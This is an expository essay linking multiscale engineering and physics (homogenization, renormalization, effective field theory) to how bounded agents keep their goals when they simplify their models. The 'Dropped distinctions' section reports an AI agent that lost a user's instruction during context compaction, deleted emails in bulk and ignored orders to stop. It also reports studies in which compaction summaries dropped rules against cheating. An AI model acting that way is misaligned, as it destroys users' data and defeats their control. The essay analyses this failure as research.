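# Choosing a level of abstraction without losing track of goals: what multiscale engineering and physics suggest for bounded agents

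## What can go wrong when an agent changes its level of detail?

A bounded agent is a person or machine that pursues goals with limited time, memory or computing power. It cannot describe its surroundings completely, so it relies on simplified descriptions. The best simplification depends on the task, and a capable agent switches between several. Engineers also use simplified descriptions, such as when they compute the flow of air over a wing without following each molecule. When the description changes, an engineer may calculate the wrong force, and an agent may end up pursuing something other than its goal.

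Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent within the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot, even in principle, store an accurate, detailed model of it. They add that even an agent that knew the correct laws of physics and starting conditions might only be able to work out the consequences roughly. In either case, the agent needs coarser models, with objects such as tables and chairs, and must decide when to switch to more accurate ones. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, illustrate the need for simplified models with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map so complete that it is as large as the country and useless. They also show a satellite photograph of Princeton beside two maps of the town, one for cyclists and one for drivers.

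Suppose a cyclist has to cross such a town to catch a train. The cyclists' map is a *fine model* that records the street, the slope and whether there is a cycle lane at each point. The drivers' map is a *coarse model*, which describes the same town with fewer variables, perhaps only the name of the road. An *abstraction map* assigns each state of the fine model to one state of the coarse model, so that "on Mill Street, in the cycle lane" and "on Mill Street, among the lorries" both become "on Mill Street". A *utility function* gives each state a number for how good it is by the agent's goals; the cyclist's might reward catching the train and penalize riding among lorries. An *ontology* is the set of things and states that can exist according to a model. Cycle lanes are in the ontology of the cyclists' map but not in that of the drivers' map. In engineering, the *quantity of interest* is the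 particular number a calculation is meant to find, such as the minutes to the station.

A cyclist who plans with the drivers' map can run into three kinds of trouble. The map may not mark cycle lanes, so a safe route and a dangerous one look alike. It may list every road's travel time by car rather than by bicycle. Or the cyclist may have resolved to "keep to the green routes", and the new map has no green routes.

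### Dropped distinctions

An AI agent built on a language model can lose track of a goal when a coarser description leaves something out. Such an agent works from a text record of its session, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record nears that limit, the software replaces it with a summary written by a model, a step that developers call compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents from a personal computer. The set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). On the real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk and ignored several orders to stop. Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026),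 was that the larger inbox had triggered compaction and the agent had lost the original instruction in the process.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on the incident, in which an agent was given a similar instruction in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but made at least one unapproved deletion afterwards in 30 of them. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. Unapproved deletions followed in 2 of those sessions (8 percent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) where the summary had dropped it. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction accounts for much of the harm but not all of it. In one session printed in the paper, the summary had also changed the task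 from suggesting deletions to making them.

In modeling terms, the summary is a coarse state that two different histories can lead to, one in which the user said to wait and one in which the user did not. Deleting a message is acceptable only if the user did not say to wait.

This kind of loss may not show up in benchmark scores. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on long tasks with compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. In two of the tasks, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Yet for the two models with the largest context limits, scores hardly changed when the researchers forced compaction earlier and therefore more often. An older model with a smaller limit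 did get worse on one benchmark, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover the rules that way because they existed only in the discarded text. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

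### Wrong values

A coarse model can keep the distinction between good and bad outcomes and still get their probabilities wrong. Ho and colleagues describe someone who plans to pull a coffee table across a living room, using a simplified model that includes the table's movement but ignores the effect of backing into the couch. In their formal version, the simplified task has the same states and utility function as the real one but fewer rules of cause and effect. Stumbling over the couch is therefore still a possible state, and just as undesirable, but its probability in the model is wrong. The plan fails in the real room despite looking good in the model, so they judge a simplification by how its plan performs in the actual task.

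Engineers face the same problem with the strength of materials. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study by the US National Research Council, describes a model that predicts a component's average stress well but its maximum stress with much less certainty. A part tends to fail where the stress is highest, so a model that is good on average may be useless for deciding whether the part is safe. Asking for the maximum stress still makes sense, because the component has a true maximum and a better calculation would bring the model's estimate closer to it.

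### Missing terms: the diamond maximizer

If the new model contains nothing that corresponds to the goal, better calculation does not help. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that has been taught classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, its utility function has no definite value for any state.

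The standard illustration is the diamond maximizer, an imagined agent whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses diamond because its definition seems crisp: carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with type number 6 and a list of the atoms bound to it. As long as the model consists of such objects, the utility function can measure diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

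The agent then gets evidence for nuclear physics. The better model has protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type 6, so the count is zero for every possible future, even one full of diamond. An agent that maximizes expected utility may still keep acting rather than become indifferent. Suppose it gives a probability of 99.9 percent to the nuclear model and 0.1 percent to some model that still contains basic atoms. The nuclear model adds the same amount to every action's score, so the remaining 0.1 percent settles every choice. In Arbital's example, that remainder goes to a strange hypothesis in which the world is really made of classical atoms, and a giant computer somewhere in it simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to increase the diamond in that supposed outer world, and it is hard to predict what it would do to this one.

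The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as "whatever has a nucleus with six protons". Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it, though de Blanc had proposed a way of matching the states of small models. Rebinding also requires decisions that the designers never made. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The designers' original goal doesn't specify whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond, because they had never heard of neutrons.

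The thought experiment assumes unlimited computing power, but according to Arbital, a bounded agent is likely to run into the same trouble sooner. Such an agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. It is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it finds new physics, and its old utility function may fail to fit that representation too. Revolutions in physics are rare, and people have come through several with their values intact. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this to the fact that everything humans value exists in high-level models, so discoveries about quarks don't affect it, although they would like to know what happens when the high level itself changes.

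### When a goal survives

For dropped distinctions, there is an exact test. Write φ for the abstraction map, so that φ(s) is the coarse state belonging to the fine state s; *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) uses this notation, and collects all the fine states with the same coarse state into a group. Let U be the utility function on fine states. The goal survives coarse-graining exactly if there is a utility function V on coarse states such that V(φ(s)) = U(s) for every s. Such a V exists if and only if

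φ(s) = φ(t) implies U(s) = U(t).

When the map merges several fine states into one coarse state, those fine states must all have the same utility. Otherwise, V would need more than one value at that coarse state. If their utilities are equal, V can take the value they share.

In a small example from the inbox, a promotional email is either deleted or kept, and the user has told the agent either to go ahead or to wait, which gives four fine-grained states. The utilities are invented.

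| Fine state | Utility | Map that forgets the instruction | Map that forgets it only for kept emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, go-ahead given | 1 | deleted | deleted with permission |
| Deleted, told to wait | −9 | deleted | deleted without permission |
| Kept, go-ahead given | 0 | kept | kept |
| Kept, told to wait | 0 | kept | kept |

Forgetting the instruction altogether fails the test, because "deleted" then covers both a state worth 1 and a state worth −9. Forgetting it only for kept emails passes, and leaves three coarse states instead of four. A variable can matter to the goal in one part of the model and not in another, so it isn't enough to ask whether it is relevant overall.

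In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, Dean, Givan and Leach (2013) start from the same test to simplify planning problems. They put two states in one block exactly when both carry the same reward, which gives the coarsest grouping that loses nothing. They then relax this test by calling a grouping ε-uniform if the values within each block differ by at most ε. The smallest ε that works for a block is its spread, the highest utility in it minus the lowest, which is a first measure of what merging its states loses. In the table, the spread is 0 for "kept" and 10 for "deleted".

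Any single utility an agent assigns to a merged group will be wrong for some member by at least half the spread between the group's highest and lowest utilities. For "deleted", which is worth 1 with the user's go-ahead and −9 without it, −4 minimizes the worst-case error but is still off by 5 in both cases. If the agent uses the average instead, and 95 of every 100 past deletions had the user's go-ahead, the utility of "deleted" is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5. This is higher than the 0 for keeping the email, so the agent will delete it even when the user has said to wait.

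The spread is a crude measure. A wide spread does no harm in a group that the agent never enters, and a spread of zero does not make the model's predictions right. Dean and colleagues also require merged states to lead to other blocks with nearly the same probabilities. For the diamond maximizer, no one can compute a spread, because its utility function covers only the old atomic states. If it had a map from nuclear states back to atomic ones, each nuclear state could inherit the utility of its atomic counterpart, and the equal-utility condition would hold automatically. Carbon-12 and carbon-14, for example, would both map to "carbon" and have the same utility. The agent has neither this map nor a reason to think that it would merge the right things.

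### Why engineering is a reasonable place to look

Oden and Prudhomme (2002), in *Estimation of Modeling Error in Computational Mechanics*, start from the fact that a model fine enough to capture the events of interest may be too complex to solve. Engineers can still treat it as a base model, the standard against which they measure every coarser one. On that basis, Oden, Prudhomme and Bauman (2007), in *Estimating and Control of Modeling Error*, estimate the error in a chosen quantity of interest. The National Research Council holds that statements about error are well founded only for specified quantities. Likewise, for an agent with a goal, a coarse model's accuracy about what the agent is after matters more than its general accuracy.

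The National Research Council uses a bowling ball to show the limits of the engineers' confidence. The task is to predict how long the ball takes to fall 100 meters when the only available tower is 60 meters high. A model that includes gravity but not air resistance, fitted to drops from up to 50 meters, correctly predicts the fall time from 60 meters. It is still hard to quantify how far to trust the model at 100 meters, and the model would be a poor choice for a basketball, which air slows much more.

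The comparison with engineering could also fail because an agent can lose track of its goal while simplifying its model. The National Research Council defines a quantity of interest as a number that matters to stakeholders, usually because it informs a decision. Those stakeholders are outside the calculation, so an engineer who switches to a coarser model of a bracket may get the maximum stress wrong but will not forget that the client asked for it. An agent carries its own quantity of interest, often in the same memory and the same terms that it is simplifying. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem with a separate program that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to each summary. It preserved more than 90 percent of them, compared with an average of 17 percent for ordinary summaries. The same method would do little for the diamond maximizer, since an instruction to count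 type-6 objects, even preserved word for word, still matches nothing in a nuclear model. The engineering methods assume a fixed quantity of interest, so we need to test how much of them still works when the terms of the goal can change along with the model.

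## When can fine detail be replaced by an average?

A wall built from many thin layers is simple enough to solve with or without its fine detail, so an engineer can calculate exactly how much error comes from leaving the detail out. The fine model lists the conductivity of every layer, meaning how easily heat passes through it. The coarse model has one conductivity for the whole wall. *Homogenization* is the mathematics of finding that number or, more generally, of replacing a finely varying material with a uniform one that has the same large-scale behavior. In *Multi-Scale Modeling of Physical Phenomena*, Oden, Prudhomme and colleagues treat homogenized models as stand-ins for the detailed base model.

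### From many layers to one conductivity

Suppose the wall has thickness 1 and consists of alternating layers of equal thickness, with conductivities 1 and 9. One layer of each kind makes a *cell*, the piece that repeats. Write η for the thickness of a cell divided by the thickness of the wall, so a wall with 100 cells has η = 0.01. *Scale separation* means that this ratio is small. If T(x) is the steady temperature at depth x, k the conductivity and f the heat produced at x, then

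−(k(x/η) T′)′ = f,

where a prime means a rate of change. Heat flow is conductivity times temperature gradient, and the flow changes only where something produces heat. The coefficient k(x/η) jumps between 1 and 9 at every layer, so a direct calculation needs several grid points per layer.

A grid too coarse to resolve the layers does not work. Rowan, Doostan and Maute (2026), in *Nonlinear Elliptic Homogenization with Parametric Deep Ritz Method*, tried this on a similar problem with 20 cells, writing the temperature as a sum of smooth waves. With too few waves to follow the oscillating material, even the overall temperature profile was wrong. An accurate answer took 200 waves, but only 10 after homogenization.

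*Lectures on Periodic Homogenization of Elliptic Systems* (2017) derives the uniform material by a *two-scale expansion*. This treats position as two separate variables: x locates a point in the wall, and y = x/η locates it within its cell. The trial solution is

T = T₀(x, y) + ηT₁(x, y) + η²T₂(x, y) + …,

with every term repeating from cell to cell in y. Since y changes 1/η times as fast as x, the gradient of each term is its rate of change in x plus 1/η times its rate of change in y. Substituting this into the heat equation and collecting equal powers of η gives three equations:

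1. The terms in 1/η² prevent T₀ from varying within a cell, so T₀ depends on x alone. It is the smooth, large-scale temperature.
2. The terms in 1/η require k(y)(T₀′ + ∂T₁/∂y) to be constant throughout a cell. The solution is T₁ = χ(y)T₀′(x), where χ repeats from cell to cell and satisfies the *cell problem*, (k(y)(1 + χ′(y)))′ = 0.
3. The terms without η, averaged over a cell, give the coarse model, −k₀T₀″ = f. The *effective conductivity* k₀ is the average of k(y)(1 + χ′(y)) over the cell.

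Solving the cell problem means imposing an average temperature gradient of 1 on a single cell and finding how the temperature varies inside it. The function χ, called the *corrector*, is the amount by which that temperature differs from a straight line.

In one dimension the cell problem has an exact solution, which *Multiscale Modelling and Inverse Problems* (2010) works out. The quantity k(1 + χ′) equals some constant c, so 1 + χ′ = c/k. Because χ returns to its starting value after each cell, χ′ averages to zero and c/k must average to 1. The constant is therefore the harmonic mean of the conductivities, the reciprocal of the average of 1/k:

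k₀ = 1 / (½ × 1/1 + ½ × 1/9) = 1.8.

The plain average, 5, would overstate the heat loss almost threefold. Heat crossing the wall must pass through every poorly conducting layer, and the layers that conduct well can't compensate. If the heat flowed along the layers, each layer would have the same temperature gradient, their flows would add, and 5 would be correct. The right average therefore depends on the direction of the flow, even for this simple material.

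### Which goals survive

If the temperature falls by 1 across the wall and there is no heat source inside, the average gradient is 1, ignoring its sign. The local gradient is 1 + χ′ = 1.8/k, which is 1.8 in the poor conductor and 0.2 in the good one. In the uniform wall, the gradient is 1 everywhere.

| Quantity | Layered wall | Uniform wall |
|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stored energy: average of ½ × conductivity × gradient² | 0.9 | 0.9 |
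| Average of gradient² | 1.64 | 1 |
| Largest gradient | 1.8 | 1 |
| Share of the wall with a gradient above 1.5 | half | none |

Suppose a layer cracks when the gradient in it exceeds 1.5. Every poorly conducting layer cracks, but the coarse model predicts no damage because its gradient is 1. The real wall starts to crack at an average gradient of 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83, while the coarse model predicts cracking only above 1.5. An agent controlling the heating could safely use the coarse model if its utility function depended only on heat loss, but not if it also penalized cracks.

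Whether an average can replace the fine detail depends on the mathematical form of the goal. Totals and averages of the gradient can be calculated from the averaged gradient because deviations above and below the average cancel out. Squares, maximums and thresholds generally can't. For example, squaring the average gradient gives a different number from averaging the squared gradient. Energy contains a square but can still be calculated from averages, because it is half the product of flow and gradient. Conservation of heat prevents these two from oscillating in step, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages.

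Because energy survives averaging, Le Bris, Legoll and Ruget (2026), in *Effective approximations of solutions to highly oscillatory diffusion equations from coarse measurements*, can recover an effective coefficient in two dimensions from three energy measurements. They point out that the fine structure can't be recovered this way without strong assumptions, since infinitely many structures give the same large-scale measurements.

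A second wall, with layers of conductivity 1.5 and 2.25, also has a harmonic mean conductivity of 1.8, but at an average gradient of 1 its local gradients are only 1.2 and 0.8, so it doesn't crack. The coarse model describes both walls identically even though only the first cracks, so the goal of avoiding cracks fails the equal-utility test. A designer who compares walls only by the coarse model has no reason to prefer the intact one.

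Multiplying the coarse gradient T₀′ by 1 + χ′, where χ is the corrector, recovers the local values of 1.8 and 0.2. Alternatively, the agent can keep the coarse model and lower its threshold from 1.5 to 0.83. Either way, someone has to solve the cell problem first, because the effective coefficient, which is also 1.8, is not enough to determine the local gradients.

### What the theorems guarantee

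In the layered wall, χ rises from 0 to 0.4 across one layer and falls back to 0 across the next. The coarse temperature is therefore wrong by at most 0.4η, which is 0.04 with 10 cells and 0.0004 with 1,000. But the gradient is wrong by 0.8 in every layer, however thin the layers are.

In *An introduction to the qualitative and quantitative theory of homogenization*, Neukamm (2017) proves the general version for one-dimensional materials whose conductivity varies smoothly. The error in temperature shrinks in proportion to η. The gradient converges only *weakly*, meaning that its average over any fixed stretch of the material becomes correct, but its values at individual points need not. Adding the corrector makes the typical error in the gradient shrink in proportion to η as well. The remaining error depends on how sharply the coarse temperature profile curves. In a wall with no heat source,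 the profile is straight, so the corrected solution is exact.

When the layers are thin, a uniform wall with the correct conductivity k₀ therefore has nearly the same peak temperature as the layered wall, but not the same peak gradient. If the wall produces heat at a rate of 1 throughout and both faces stay at temperature 0, the peak temperature approaches 1/(8k₀) as the layers get thinner, which is about 0.069. Using the plain average of the conductivities in place of k₀ would give 0.025.

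Neukamm's main theorem covers periodic materials in any number of dimensions, including those whose conductivity jumps suddenly, as between layers. If the conductivity stays between two fixed positive bounds, the temperature converges to that of the uniform material, while the temperature gradient and the heat flow converge weakly. The theory extends to random materials if their statistics are the same everywhere (stationarity) and averages over ever larger regions of one sample approach the average over all possible samples (ergodicity).

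Without periodicity or randomness of this kind, a sequence of ever finer materials still contains a subsequence that approaches some homogenized limit, as Abdulle and Nonnenmacher (2012) explain in *A posteriori error estimate in quantities of interest for the finite element*. But there is no general formula for that limit's conductivity.

### How large a sample has to be

For a material with no repeating cell, engineers average over a *representative volume element*, a sample large enough to behave like the bulk material but small enough to count as a single point in the coarse model. A sample of three neighboring layers from the wall has an effective conductivity of 1.42 if the layers' conductivities are 1, 9 and 1, but 2.45 if they are 9, 1 and 9. With 101 layers, the effective conductivity is either 1.79 or 1.81, so it hardly depends on where the sample is taken.

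*Representative Volume Element* (Hari Sankar R and Singh, 2025) describes a test that Hill proposed in 1963 for whether a sample of a composite is representative of its stiffness. An engineer finds the sample's effective stiffness twice, once with prescribed displacements on its boundary and once with prescribed forces. The sample is representative if the two values nearly agree. Prescribed displacements overestimate the stiffness and prescribed forces underestimate it, but the gap closes as the sample grows. Periodic boundary conditions, which make the fine-scale fluctuations match on opposite faces, give a value in between and work well even for small samples.

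### Where averaging breaks down

**Scales that are not separated.** If the wall is a single cell (η = 1), the coarse model still gives the correct heat flow of 1.8. But halfway through the wall, the temperature has fallen by 0.9 if the poor conductor comes first and by 0.1 if it comes second. The coarse model gives 0.5 in both cases. Similar errors occur in a wall with many cells if the heat source varies over distances as short as a cell, because the coarse temperature then curves sharply.

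**Extreme contrast.** The contrast of a material is its highest conductivity divided by its lowest, which is 9 for the wall. In a material with extreme contrast, balls of a good conductor might be scattered at random through a very poor one, just densely enough that overlapping balls nearly form a connected path across the material. Current then has to follow long, winding chains of balls or leak across the gaps between them. A small sample may contain a complete path or none, so its conductivity is a poor guide to the bulk conductivity.

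Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher (2026), in *Homogenization at a polynomial scale in high contrast*, study how far one has to zoom out before a high-contrast material behaves like a uniform one. They measure this length in units of the distance beyond which parts of the material are statistically independent. Earlier methods gave upper bounds that grow at least exponentially with a power of the contrast. *A coarse-graining theory for elliptic operators and homogenization in high contrast* (2025) gives a much smaller bound, which grows like the exponential of the squared logarithm of the contrast. The 2026 paper proves that a fixed power of the contrast is enough.

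If all the unknown constants were 1 and the contrast were one million, the 2025 bound would be about 10⁸³ and the new one about 10⁶. The theorem rules out the astronomical lengths, but it doesn't give the real constants, which depend on the dimension and the accuracy required, so an engineer can't use it to choose a sample size.

According to *On representation of macroscopic crack in periodic fine-scale discrete mechanical models* (Raisinger and Eliáš, 2026), it is well established that a representative volume exists for materials that are elastic or harden under load. Its existence is controversial for materials that soften, or carry less force as they stretch further, such as concrete under tension. *Asymptotic Expansion Homogenization of Discrete Fine-Scale Models with Rotational Degrees of Freedom* (2015) compares simulated concrete samples of 25, 50 and 100 millimeters. Up to the peak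 load, damage spread throughout each sample, and sample size did not affect the average response. After the peak, damage gathered in a narrow band, and the response depended on sample size.

When deformation concentrates in a crack, the average strain depends on the size of the sample. A crack that opens by 0.1 millimeters adds 0.4 percent to the average strain of a 25-millimeter sample, but only 0.1 percent to that of a 100-millimeter sample. Taking a larger sample doesn't remove this dependence, because the crack's contribution keeps shrinking as the sample grows. In compression, where the deformation stayed spread out, the simulated response did not depend on sample size.

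Boundary conditions that are harmless before cracking can also cause errors once a crack forms. Raisinger and Eliáš report that ordinary periodic conditions make the material seem too ductile when a crack runs at an angle to the sample's sides, because the crack must match up on opposite faces. In their simulations, shifting the neighboring copies of the sample so that the crack continues from one into the next consistently produced a single band of predictable length. Another remedy is to use the average only while it is valid. In *Adaptive Multiscale Homogenization of the Lattice Discrete Particle Model* (2017), each block of the coarse model starts with an elastic average and switches to a fine-scale sample of the same volume once its stress meets a set criterion.

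### Computing averages only where the coarse model needs them

E and Engquist's *heterogeneous multiscale method* finds the effective coefficients during the calculation instead of tabulating them beforehand. In the version that Abdulle and Nonnenmacher analyze, the engineer divides the body into coarse blocks much larger than the fine structure and places one or more small sampling domains in each block. The computer imposes the local coarse gradient on each sampling domain, solves the fine equation there, and averages the resulting flow to get the coefficients of the coarse equation. This is the cell problem again, applied to a small piece of the actual material.

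Computing fine detail only in small samples can greatly reduce the number of grid points. Fully resolving a cube with 1,000 cells along each edge and 20 grid points across each cell requires 20,000³ points, or 8 trillion. Dividing the cube into 10 coarse blocks along each edge and sampling one cell in each block reduces the fine calculations to 1,000 × 20³ points, or 8 million.

The error has three parts. Two come from the coarse grid and the grid inside the sampling domains, and finer grids reduce them. The third comes from the sampling domain. For a periodic material, this third part disappears if the domain contains a whole number of cells, has periodic boundary conditions, and the calculation ignores any slow variation of the material across the domain. If the engineer doesn't know the period and uses simpler boundary conditions, Abdulle and Nonnenmacher give a bound proportional to η/δ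 + δ, where η is the width of a cell and δ is the width of the domain. Widening the domain reduces the error from its artificial boundary but blurs more of the material's large-scale variation. For η = 0.001, the bound is smallest when δ is about 0.03, or some 32 cells.

The sampling domains also contain local gradients, so they would reveal the 1.8 in the layered wall, but only if the engineer had placed a domain there. The engineer would miss a weak spot between two domains.

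### Learned averages

If conductivity depends on temperature, the effective value changes as the solution changes. A conventional program then has to re-solve the cell problem at many points and at every step toward the solution, possibly tens of thousands of times. Rowan and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the corrector for a whole range of temperatures and gradients. They needed no solved examples because the true corrector minimizes a known energy, so they could train the network to minimize that energy directly. After about three hours of training, 100 evaluations of the heat flow and its derivatives took 2.7 seconds, compared with 949 seconds for their conventional solver. They see no reason to expect the network to be accurate outside the range of temperatures and gradients used in training.

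As with the layered wall, the network's errors were larger in the fine detail than in the averages. For a composite with petal-shaped inclusions, the corrector was off by 4.7 percent, but the effective conductivity at a temperature not used in training was off by only 0.15 percent (0.660 instead of 0.659). In a harder problem, where conductivity also depended on the gradient, the corrector was off by 17 percent and the heat flow by 0.2 percent. An agent concerned with heat loss could ignore such errors, but not one concerned with cracks. The corrector's peak values for the composite were off by 2 percent, but these are peaks in temperature, and the wall cracks because of peaks in the gradient.

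Kröpfl, Peterseim and Ullmann (2025), in *Neural Network Localized Orthogonal Decomposition for Numerical Homogenization of Diffusion Operators*, do not assume that the material is periodic. Their network takes a patch of a random material and returns the coefficients of the coarse equation for that patch. They tested it on one new material at each of three levels of contrast. The root-mean-square error in the solution was 0.00012 at a contrast of about 3,300, 0.00038 at about 22,500 and 0.00094 at about 563,000. For comparison, the solution of the same problem with a uniform conductivity of 1 peaks at about 0.07. They measured the errors against the coarse solution from the conventional method, so the figures cover only the error the network adds, not the error from averaging itself. The datasets contained 800 materials for the lowest contrast and 3,200 for the other two; with only 300,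 the errors were two to four times as large.

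## Which small-scale details still matter at a large scale?

Homogenization replaces fine detail in a single step, and it relies on that detail being much smaller than the whole system. Some systems don't meet this condition. In carbon dioxide at about 31°C and 73 atmospheres, liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and random variations in density extend over very long distances. Physicists study such systems by *renormalization*, which removes detail a little at a time (Holovatch, 2018, *Introduction to renormalization*). In each step, they remove some of the variables, write a model of the same form for the rest, and adjust its parameters so that chosen predictions stay the same.

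### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1), like small magnets. Each spin tends to agree with its neighbors. The *coupling* K measures how strongly, and equals the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. The probability of a whole row s₁, s₂, s₃, … is proportional to

exp(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + …)).

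Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, remove every second spin. The spin s₂ appears only in the factor exp(Ks₂(s₁ + s₃)). They sum this factor over s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1, which removes s₂ without changing the probabilities of the remaining spins. The sum is 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)), where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. It equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they disagree.

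The new model has no s₂, so s₁ and s₃ are now neighbors with some coupling K′ of their own. This contributes a factor proportional to exp(K′) if they agree and exp(−K′) if they disagree. The ratio between the two cases must be the same in both models, so exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, or equivalently

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

In a long row, the correlation between two spins, meaning the average of their product, is tanh K for neighbors and (tanh K)ʳ for spins r places apart. For K = 1, tanh K is about 0.76 and its square is about 0.58, so K′ is about 0.66. Surviving spins that were two places apart are now neighbors, and their correlation is still 0.58. Every pair of survivors keeps its original correlation in the same way. If the physicist had kept K = 1 for the shorter row, the correlation between neighbors would have been 0.76.

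### What happens to a goal

Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of all the spins, where each spin is 1 if it points up and −1 if it points down. The shorter row leaves out half of the spins, but the agent can replace each missing one with its expected value given its two neighbors, which is tanh(K(s₁ + s₃)). At K = 1, this is about 0.96 if both neighbors point up, −0.96 if both point down, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

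Each surviving spin has a missing spin on either side and accounts for half of the expected value of each. Its correct weight in the utility function therefore rises from 1 to 1.96. Further steps raise it again:

| Share of spins removed | Coupling | Correct weight of each remaining spin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.66 | 1.96 |
| 3/4 | 0.35 | 3.67 |
| 7/8 | 0.11 | 5.89 |

An agent that copied the old weight of 1 into the shorter row would have a different goal. Suppose the agent must give up 3 units of utility to turn one surviving spin from down to up, while the other survivors stay as they are. After the first step, the change is worth 2 × 1.96, or about 3.9, so the agent should make the change. With the copied weight it is worth only 2, and the agent would refuse. Multiplying every weight by 1.96 would change no decision if the utility function contained only spins, but the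 error matters here because the loss of 3 does not change along with the weights.

Goals with thresholds change more. For example, a ring of 100 spins might have a utility of 1 if every spin points up and 0 otherwise. When every other spin is removed, the state in which all 50 remaining spins point up still fits the description "every spin up". But each removed spin between two up spins has a 1.8 percent chance of pointing down, so the chance that all 50 removed spins point up is only about 40 percent. The correct utility of that coarse state is therefore about 0.4.

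Neither goal passes the equal-utility test, because one coarse state covers fine states with different utilities. An expected value is a weaker substitute, valid only under the conditions used to calculate it. For example, at K = 0.5, a missing spin between two up spins has an expected value of 0.76 instead of 0.96. The formula also assumes that only its neighbors influence a missing spin, so it fails if the agent's actions influence the spins it has stopped tracking.

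### Relevant and irrelevant terms

Repeating the step shows which parts of a model still matter. In the table, the coupling falls toward zero, where the spins are independent. Zero is a *fixed point*, a value that the step leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by a roughly constant factor. Physicists call a term *relevant* if its factor is greater than 1, *irrelevant* if it is less than 1, and *marginal* if it is exactly 1. After ten steps, a factor of 1.5 makes a deviation about 58 times larger, while a factor of 0.5 makes it about 1,000 times smaller.

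A weak magnetic field that favors "up" at every spin is a relevant term when the coupling is strong. Removing a spin transfers the field's effect on it to its neighbors, so the field per remaining spin grows by the same factors as the weights in the table, first 1.96, then 1.87, then 1.60. For very large K the factor is almost 2. A field too weak to much affect one isolated spin can therefore line up a large group.

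Irrelevant terms explain why very different materials can behave alike. Holovatch writes the energy of a three-dimensional magnet as a series in powers of its local magnetization, and reports that terms above the fourth power do not affect its behavior near the critical temperature. Xenon and iron fluoride differ in almost every microscopic respect, but they behave similarly near their critical points. The difference in density between liquid and gaseous xenon shrinks as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, with an exponent of about 0.33. The strength of the alternating up-and-down magnetic order in iron fluoride shrinks with the same exponent.

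"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to large-scale predictions. An agent can still care about a term that shrinks at every coarse-graining step. For example, once the effective conductivity of a layered wall is known, the local temperature gradients aren't needed to predict its total heat flow, but they determine whether the wall cracks.

### Effective field theory

Particle physicists use the same approach to leave out heavy particles. An *effective field theory* describes only the light ones, and includes the influence of the heavy ones through adjusted interactions between the light ones. Skiba (2010), in *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements*, works through a case in which two light particles scatter by exchanging a heavy particle of mass M. Let λ be the strength of its coupling to the light particles and p the momentum it carries between them,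 in units where the speed of light is 1. Apart from factors that are the same in both theories, the exchange contributes

λ²/(M² − p²) = (λ²/M²)(1 + p²/M² + p⁴/M⁴ + …).

The effective theory replaces the exchange of a heavy particle with a contact interaction, in which the light particles affect each other directly with strength c. Choosing c = λ²/M² reproduces the first term of the series. In this step, called *matching*, the physicist calculates the same process in both theories and sets the coefficients of the simpler one so that the results agree. *Effective Field Theory*, a set of lectures, does this at the mass of the heavy particle, where both theories must predict the same scattering of light particles. When a calculation moves down in energy past several such masses, the physicist switches theories and matches again at each one.

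Physicists can also use the series to estimate the error, a method called *power counting*. If p is a tenth of M, the contact interaction alone is off by 1 percent, and adding the next term reduces the error to 0.01 percent. If p is half of M, the errors are 25 percent and 6 percent. As p approaches M, extra terms stop helping, and the physicist has to put the heavy particle back into the theory. Physicists know the ratio p/M before they solve the detailed theory, so an agent with a similar ratio for its own models could tell in advance when to switch to a more detailed one.

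Power counting works even when nobody knows the detailed theory. In that case, physicists write down every interaction that the known symmetries allow, up to the power of 1/M that their accuracy requires, and measure the coefficients. Skiba adds that they can estimate the energy at which the effective theory will break down by measuring, at low energies, how its predictions change with energy. In Skiba's example, Julian Schwinger calculated the electron's magnetic moment before physicists understood the weak interaction. His calculation left that interaction out and still agreed with experiment to within a few percent.

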